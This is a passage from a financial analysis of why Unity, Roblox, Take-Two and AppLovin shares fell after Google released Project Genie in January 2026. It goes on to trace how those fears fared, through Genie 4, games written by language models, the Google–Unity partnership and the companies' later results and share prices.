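A finding by Borri and colleagues makes AppLovin's fall even more surprising. They measured how each company's shares moved in weeks when use of AI language models grew unusually fast, based on records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. Of all the companies now in the S&P 500, AppLovin had the strongest positive link to this growth. Its shares had tended to rise when AI use was growing, but on 30 January they fell after an AI release. This could happen if investors were unsure how AI would affect AppLovin and kept changing their minds. The measure also concerns language models, which may affect an advertising company quite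 differently from a world model.

Investors may have believed Svanda's argument about lost advertising space, though it is weak in AppLovin's case. They may also have sold anything they associated with mobile games, or treated AppLovin as one more software company.

A fourth possibility is competition from Meta in mobile advertising, which UBS cited alongside Project Genie when it cut its price target for Unity. If investors already feared this competition on 30 January, it would help explain why Unity and AppLovin, which compete in advertising, fell the most. It would not explain the fall in Roblox's shares, because Roblox gets nearly all its money from Robux.

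The answer matters for Unity because two thirds of its revenue comes from advertising. If advertising also made up two thirds of Unity's value, and that business fell 17% as AppLovin did, it would account for 11.3 percentage points of Unity's 24.2% fall. Unity's tools would then have had to lose 39% of their value to produce the rest, compared with the 73% calculated earlier on the assumption that advertising was unharmed. So nearly half of Unity's fall may have come from whatever hurt AppLovin, and nobody has shown that this was Project Genie.

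A later announcement gives some support to the idea that investors distinguish between these companies. On 7 October 2026, Google and Unity announced a partnership to let people make games without writing code. *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders* (Moadel, 2026) reported that before the New York market opened that day, Unity was up 4%, Roblox was down 4% and Take-Two was steady. The idea of making a game from a description was much the same as in January, but Unity was now Google's partner. Investors marked up Unity, which stood to gain, and marked down Roblox, whose users might go elsewhere. However, these were small moves in thin early trading, and the October news involved a different product.

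### Genie 3 was already public

Google announced Genie 3, with videos of its worlds, on 5 August 2025, almost six months before it released Project Genie. If investors sold in January because they had learned what world models could do, they should already have sold in August.

There is no sign that they did so on any lasting scale. Unity, Roblox and Take-Two touched six-month lows on 30 January, so none of them had traded so cheaply at any point in August. Unity's shares cost roughly $42 in September, when Svanda first warned about the company, judging by the losses Svanda later reported. They cost less than that on the eve of Project Genie's release.

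This comparison cannot show what happened on the day of the August announcement. Even daily prices would be hard to interpret for Unity, because the company published its quarterly results on 6 August, and a move that week could reflect either the results or Genie 3. The comparison is also a weak test for Roblox, whose shares could have fallen a long way that month without coming near their January price. It does rule out a lasting fall of a quarter in Unity's value caused by Genie 3's debut.

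The January release allowed shorter visits and had fewer features than the version Google showed in August. But investors learned from it that Google could offer the model to paying customers, and that people outside Google could use it to make things that looked like Nintendo's games. An investor who had dismissed the August videos as carefully chosen could reasonably take the January ones more seriously.

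But share prices can also move on old news. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) describes the best-known example, that of EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company. On Sunday 3 May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about a possible breakthrough in cancer drugs that EntreMed had the rights to develop. The company's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday and closed near $52, more than four times Friday's price. Other biotechnology shares also rose.

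The journal *Nature* had published the research more than five months earlier, and newspapers including the *Times* had covered it then. EntreMed's shares still closed above $30 throughout the next three weeks. Huberman and Regev concluded that public attention had permanently raised the price even though there was no new information.

The EntreMed case closely resembles that of Project Genie. In both, specialists had known the facts for about half a year before a burst of publicity brought them to a much wider audience, and shares in related companies moved too. The case for Project Genie as a cause is stronger in one respect, because its release added something to what Google had shown in August. EntreMed therefore makes it plausible that Project Genie caused the fall even though Genie 3 was already known. It also makes the size of the fall weaker evidence that the news was important, because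 investors quadrupled EntreMed's share price without any new information.

### Other AI announcements

Investors have sometimes taken longer than a day to react to AI. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how markets responded to two Chinese language models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th, after figures on its popularity and outside analyses had circulated. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, prices moved almost immediately. Compared with the reaction to R1, a one-day delay for Project Genie is unremarkable, and the wait for outside assessments of R1 resembles the wait for users' clips of Project Genie.

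The S&P 500 fell 1.5% around the release of each Chinese model, R1 and Kimi K3, but the large losses were at different companies. R1 seemed to show that good AI needed less computing power than people had thought, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. Kimi K3 was priced much like its best competitors and mainly gave customers another supplier. Nvidia fell only 4.6% that time, while Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that sell rival models, fell 35% and 17%. Tencent, which also develops models but has many other businesses, fell 1.3%. Taboga took this as a sign that investors were asking which companies would lose customers.

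Unity's 24% fall is therefore not unusually large for a company that investors think an AI release directly threatens. However, Taboga did not adjust these figures for market movements, and both periods contained other major news, including company results and, in 2026, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He warned that such news could hide part of a release's effect as easily as add to it, so the models' effect could be larger or smaller than the falls. The same applies to Project Genie's effect on Unity's shares on 30 January.

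Gong used the abnormal-return formula to study Anthropic's publicity about AI that modernises old computer systems, many written in COBOL, a decades-old language. Of the 31 companies in the sample, eight earned money from maintaining or replacing such systems, 16 were banks, insurers and payments companies that used them, and seven were large software and infrastructure companies that served as the benchmark. The table gives average abnormal returns around 24 February 2026, when, in Gong's judgement, the news had fully reached the market.

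| Days counted | Companies that service old systems | Companies that use them |
|---|---|---|
| 24 and 25 February | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| 23 to 25 February | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| Three trading days either side of 24 February | −7.6% | −4.8% |

Companies that sell the threatened service lost more than companies that use it, whichever days Gong counted. Similarly, Take-Two, which uses game engines, fell a third as far as Unity, which sells them. But almost all of the servicing companies' loss in the middle row came on 23 February, when CNBC covered the story, so counting from the 24th would have shown hardly any effect. Gong also found that the number of times a company mentioned old systems in its official filings did not reliably predict its loss. The difference between servicing companies and the rest fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Gong called the exercise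 exploratory.

Borri and colleagues studied many more events. They compared the fifth of companies whose shares rose most with AI use against the fifth with the lowest measured exposure. Across 29 releases by leading developers, including Google, the first group did 1.7% better over five trading days. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns cut this to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The gap was smaller for 36 releases by other developers.

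They also found that the first group outperformed the second by 0.34% a week in weeks without a major release, compared with 0.60% across all weeks. Investors were therefore revising their views of who would win and lose from AI almost continuously, as the rival explanation for Unity's fall assumes. A one-day abnormal return of −13% to −23% is exceptionally large by comparison, even allowing for how much more single companies' returns vary than averages of hundreds.

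### What each test supports

The timing suggests that Project Genie triggered the fall. Unity, Roblox and Take-Two all fell on the first full day of trading after its release, and no other news that day explains why the three fell together. But the quiet session in Tokyo and the long slide in New York suggest that investors were reacting as much to users' clips and one another's selling as to Google's announcement.

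The event study rules out the general market as the cause. Under its harshest assumptions, the software sell-off could account for up to 45% of Unity's fall, but it probably accounts for much less. Fear of world-building tools fits the losses at Unity and Roblox, but not the loss at AppLovin, an advertising company. Because Unity is also mostly an advertising company, that fear may not explain a good part of its loss either.

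The August comparison is the best evidence for the rival view, since Google showed the same model in a calmer market and Unity's shares were higher a month later. Unity's shares would probably not have fallen by anything like 24% on 30 January without Project Genie, but they would probably have fallen much less after its release if fear of AI had not built up during the month.

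## How the fears have fared since

In the ten months after the fall, Google released a better world model, language models began to write playable games, and Unity reported its first quarterly profit as a listed company. Unity's shares rose well above their pre-Genie price, while Roblox's fell far below theirs. Ten months is a short test of fears about profits five or twenty years away, but some of the effects predicted in January and February should have begun to appear.

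### Genie 4

Google announced a new model, Genie 4, on 28 October and gave it first to selected testers. On 18 November, Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers through Project Genie (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). The next day, Google also let software developers build Genie 4's 720p worlds into their own products (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

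Google improved the older model at the same time. overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reports that visits to Genie 3's worlds can now last three minutes. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) also lists real-time events, which Google had left out in January, among Genie 3's new features.

| | Genie 3, January | Genie 3, November | Genie 4, November |
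|---|---|---|---|
| Longest visit | 60 seconds | 3 minutes | About a minute |
| Events during a visit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sound | No | No | Yes |
| Access | AI Ultra subscribers in the US | Eligible AI Ultra subscribers | Eligible AI Ultra subscribers, and developers |

The newer model therefore allows shorter visits than the older one. The figure of about a minute comes from Google DeepMind's page for the model, *Genie 4*. Gangwar (2026), however, reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Genie 4 could keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3.

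This is much slower progress than an investor would have forecast in January from Google's earlier models. Genie's memory had grown sixfold in the eight months between Genie 2 and Genie 3. Almost 15 months then passed before Google announced Genie 4, so the same rate of growth would have given a memory of about 27 minutes:

6^(14.8/8) ≈ 27

Gangwar's two-minute figure may not measure quite the same thing, because Google had described Genie 3's worlds as largely consistent for several minutes, with a memory of about one minute. But none of the published figures is close to 27 minutes.

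Google made more progress in other respects. Genie 4 generates sound to match the scene, including dialogue between characters, and users can type instructions during a visit to bring in a new character or change the weather. One of Google's language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, helps with complicated events. Gangwar explained that it splits the user's request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something unplanned.

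This resembles *GameDirector*, except that *GameDirector* uses ordinary software to enforce rules, while Gemini is another AI model making predictions. Gemini can plan for a door to open after the user finds a key, but it cannot guarantee that the door will stay open.

Google DeepMind still lists many of the weaknesses that analysts pointed to in February. Objects can change or drift, especially in longer visits, after several complicated edits or when the user moves around. Interactions between several users in a shared world remain a research problem. The model outputs video and sound, so a studio would have to convert a Genie world into objects before a game engine could store it. Google DeepMind suggests filmmaking, interactive learning, spatial design, "playful exploration" and training AI agents as future uses, but does not mention making commercial games.

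### Language models that write games

In August, Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* reported that people were also making playable games by prompting language models such as Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek, and posting them on X. Many resembled *Call of Duty* or *Counter-Strike*, with titles such as "Claude of Duty". Others were about snowboarding, boat racing or exploring dungeons. Many of the games' makers used the "Gauntlet Loop", a prompting method developed by Matt Shumer, an AI investor who hosts many of the games on his website.

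These models write a program that runs the game, so the game can keep a wooden crate where the player left it or offer a rare sword exactly one time in a hundred, neither of which a world model like Genie 3 can do reliably.

Games written as code are also much cheaper to run. If a million people each played a game for ten hours, a world model would have to generate ten million hours of video, with a chip reserved for each player the whole time. A language model would write the code once, perhaps over many expensive attempts, and the players' own phones or computers could then run the game.

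This second route may therefore matter more to engine makers than Genie does. The best technical defence of Unity in February was that games need fixed rules and a stored state, but code written by a language model has both. Unity then has to argue instead that its engine saves developers from writing their own software for physics, graphics and dozens of kinds of device. That is worth less if an AI can write the software cheaply. An AI could also build the game in a free engine such as Godot, and a simple browser game may not need a commercial engine at all.

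AI tools that make games could also help Unity. A language model, like a human programmer, makes fewer mistakes if it can use physics and networking software that thousands of studios have already tested. If AI tools build games on Unity's engine, Unity gains users who could never have programmed a game themselves. The benefit to Unity depends largely on which engine the tools use and whether anyone pays for it.

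The games Axios described were mostly remakes of existing games, and it took a lot of costly prompting to get anything that looked original. Axios attributed this to the models' reliance on past material, such as clips of old games. The games' makers may also have chosen to make remakes because a copy of *Call of Duty* easily gets attention on X. They were using the models available in August, and AI companies have released newer ones since.

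Shumer predicted that AI would eventually make a full game as quickly as it makes a website, and that a small team could one day build something as large as *Grand Theft Auto VI*. He invests in AI, so he has a financial interest in such forecasts. But even he imagined someone with a good idea asking Rockstar, Take-Two's best-known label, to pay for the AI. A big publisher would still have a role in that future, but it is less clear that a company selling game engines would.

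### What Google and Unity are building

The partnership that Google and Unity announced on 7 October involves two products for making games without writing code:

- Playground is Google's own experimental tool, in which adults can generate and customise playable games from text prompts.
- Unity Spark, which the companies planned to introduce later in 2026, keeps the prompts but adds more advanced game mechanics and detailed 3D graphics. It is built on Unity's runtime.

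*Spark and Playground* (Steininger, 2026) describes Playground as a general platform and Spark as a tool for enthusiasts. Spark works in a web browser and connects to the Unity Asset Store, which has thousands of objects made by artists (Takahashi, 2026, *Google Playground and Unity Spark will enable creators to easily generate 3D games*). Google will show Playground's games across its consumer products, and Moadel reported that creators can use Google Play Games profiles for leaderboards and matchmaking.

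Spark's games run on Unity's runtime, so they have stored objects and rules like any other Unity game. This makes Spark more like the language models that write games than like Project Genie, which generates video.

The deal supports Naavik's view that Google was unlikely to want the engine business, since Google has chosen to work with an existing engine company for more ambitious games. It also gives Unity access to an audience it could not easily have reached alone.

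It is less reassuring about Unity's smallest customers. Svanda had expected people making simple games on tiny budgets to leave Unity for AI tools, and Playground is a free AI tool for making simple games. Some of its users may move up to Spark, which Moadel presented as the paid option, but others may never need to. Google also decides where Playground's games appear, which gives it considerable control over who finds them.

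By October, Bromberg was describing the purpose of these tools more modestly. In February he had promised that developers would be able to create whole casual games with prompts. In October he wrote that Spark "isn't about 'one-shotting'", meaning getting a finished game from a single prompt. He argued that asking an AI to reproduce an existing game doesn't make someone a great designer, just as retyping the opening of *War and Peace* doesn't make them Tolstoy. Spark is supposed to give people something to keep working on and polishing.

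### Unity's profit came from advertising

Unity made a net profit of $122 million in the third quarter of 2026, after losing $127 million in the same quarter of 2025. *Unity Jumps 13% on First GAAP Profit Since IPO* (Moadel, 2026) called it the company's first quarterly profit under standard US accounting rules since it listed its shares in 2020. Revenue rose 32% to $622 million, above the $567 million analysts had expected.

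Some of the profit may have been a one-off gain from Unity's sale of Supersonic, its mobile-game publishing business, on 4 August. But Unity also produced $220 million of free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after investment in equipment and software. That measure normally excludes money from selling a business, so the sale probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Most of the growth came from Vector, Unity's AI advertising system. Bromberg said its revenue had grown 126% in a year. The growth figures from February imply that Vector brought in roughly $165 million in the third quarter of 2025, so it would have added about $200 million since then. Unity's total revenue rose by only about $150 million because the company shut the ironSource advertising network and sold Supersonic in the meantime.

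Revenue from Create, Unity's engine business, was $158 million in the second quarter, only 2% higher than a year earlier despite January's price rise. Many subscribers had probably not yet renewed at the higher price, and Create's total includes some revenue that Unity no longer considers strategic, so the slow growth does not necessarily mean that Unity was losing customers. There was no sudden exodus from the engine, though long subscriptions would have delayed one.

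The evidence on advertising is clearer. Svanda had expected AI to hurt Unity's advertising business, while Jefferies had expected a surge in AI-made games to help it. The results so far look much more like Jefferies' prediction. Bromberg explained them similarly, saying that more creators make more games, and that more games need more advertising to be found.

Bromberg's explanation is hard to separate from a simpler one, that Unity's software got better at choosing advertisements. AppLovin has no game engine, yet its revenue rose 55% in the same quarter, and its management partly credited new AI advertising models. On the morning of 5 November, AppLovin's shares rose 31% and Unity's rose 13%. The investors who sold AppLovin in January because they expected AI to hurt mobile advertising have been wrong so far.

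### *Grand Theft Auto VI*

Take-Two's net bookings for the year to March were slightly above the range it forecast in February. *Grand Theft Auto VI* was then released on 19 November. Rockstar Games' *Grand Theft Auto VI Shatters Entertainment Box Office Records* (2026) put retail sales at $3.79 billion by the end of that day and called the release the biggest entertainment launch in history. The sales figure is the company's own estimate of what customers paid, including the share kept by shops and online stores.

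Rockstar also said it had sold 32.5 million copies before the release. Compton (2026), in *Take-Two stock jumps over 6% as Rockstar's long-awaited ‘GTA VI’ arrives*, gave a lower estimate of 17 million advance sales. El Español's *Los récords del GTA VI llegan a Wall Street* (2026) reported 25 million copies sold with the same $3.79 billion in revenue. That would mean an average of about $152 a copy, which seems too high, so Rockstar's count is more believable.

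The launch shows that a famous series made by a large studio can still sell very well while AI tools improve. But it does little to settle whether the January selling was justified, because even Svanda, who defended it, had expected the biggest games to stay ahead for a long time. Investors had also been waiting for this game for years, and Take-Two's share price on 29 January already included the large profits they expected from it.

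### Where the share prices went

On the morning of 7 October, Moadel recorded prices for all three companies and for SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 and trades at about a tenth of the index's level. The table's index figure for that date is an estimate based on the fund's price.

| | 29 January, close | 30 January, close | 7 October, morning | Change since 29 January | Change since 30 January |
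|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | $38.40 | $29.10 | $46.57 | +21% | +60% |
| Roblox | about $75.73 | $65.76 | $43.87 | −42% | −33% |
| Take-Two | about $239.27 | $220.30 | $201.90 | −16% | −8% |
| S&P 500 | 6,969 | 6,939 | about 7,760 | +11% | +12% |

Unity had beaten the market since the day before the fall, while the other two had done much worse than the market. If later prices showed whether the January selling was justified, investors would have been most wrong about Unity, which they sold most heavily, and most right about Roblox.

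The verdict would also depend on the date. Someone who sold Unity at $29.10 on 30 January could have bought it back for $18.36 on 17 February, 37% cheaper. By October, selling at $29.10 looked like a bad mistake. The shares then slipped to about $42 on 4 November, jumped after the results and reached $51.43 later that month.

Unity's recovery does not even show that its engine kept its value. Suppose that on 29 January a third of the share price, $12.80, was for the engine and related tools, and the other $25.60 was for advertising. If investors had since decided that the tools were worthless, advertising would have to be worth 82% more for the share to reach $46.57:

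46.57 ÷ 25.60 ≈ 1.82

That is a large increase, but Vector's revenue more than doubled in a year. Investors almost certainly still think the tools are worth something. The share price doesn't show how much, because the growth in advertising could hide even a very large loss in their value.

Roblox's fall may have little to do with Genie, though it looks like support for the sellers. The shares had been falling since November 2025, before Project Genie existed. Genie's worlds still last only minutes, and Google has not worked out how to put many users in one of them, which is what Roblox offers. Playground is a more direct competitor, because it lets people make games for free and gives them Google's audience. But Roblox's shares fell only about 4% on the morning Google and Unity announced their partnership, and they were already about 40% below their 29 January price. Weaker expectations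 for Roblox's own growth could cause a fall that large even without AI.

Take-Two's shares recovered when its game came out. El Español reported that they rose 19% in November, their best month since 2017, after four months of losses. If they ended October near the $201.90 that Moadel had recorded early that month, the rise took them back to about $240, almost exactly their price on the day Google released Project Genie. The S&P 500 had risen by about a tenth in the meantime, so Take-Two's shares had probably still done worse than the market, despite the game's record launch.

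Google released Genie 4 in the middle of this. As in January, it was giving paying subscribers access to a model it had shown earlier, and the new version had sound and could respond to instructions. But on 18 November, the day subscribers got access, Take-Two's shares rose more than 6%. Reviews of *Grand Theft Auto VI* had been excellent, and BNN Bloomberg's *‘GTA VI’ publisher Take-Two jumps as gamers relish blockbuster release* (2026) reported the rise about three hours before Google published its announcement.
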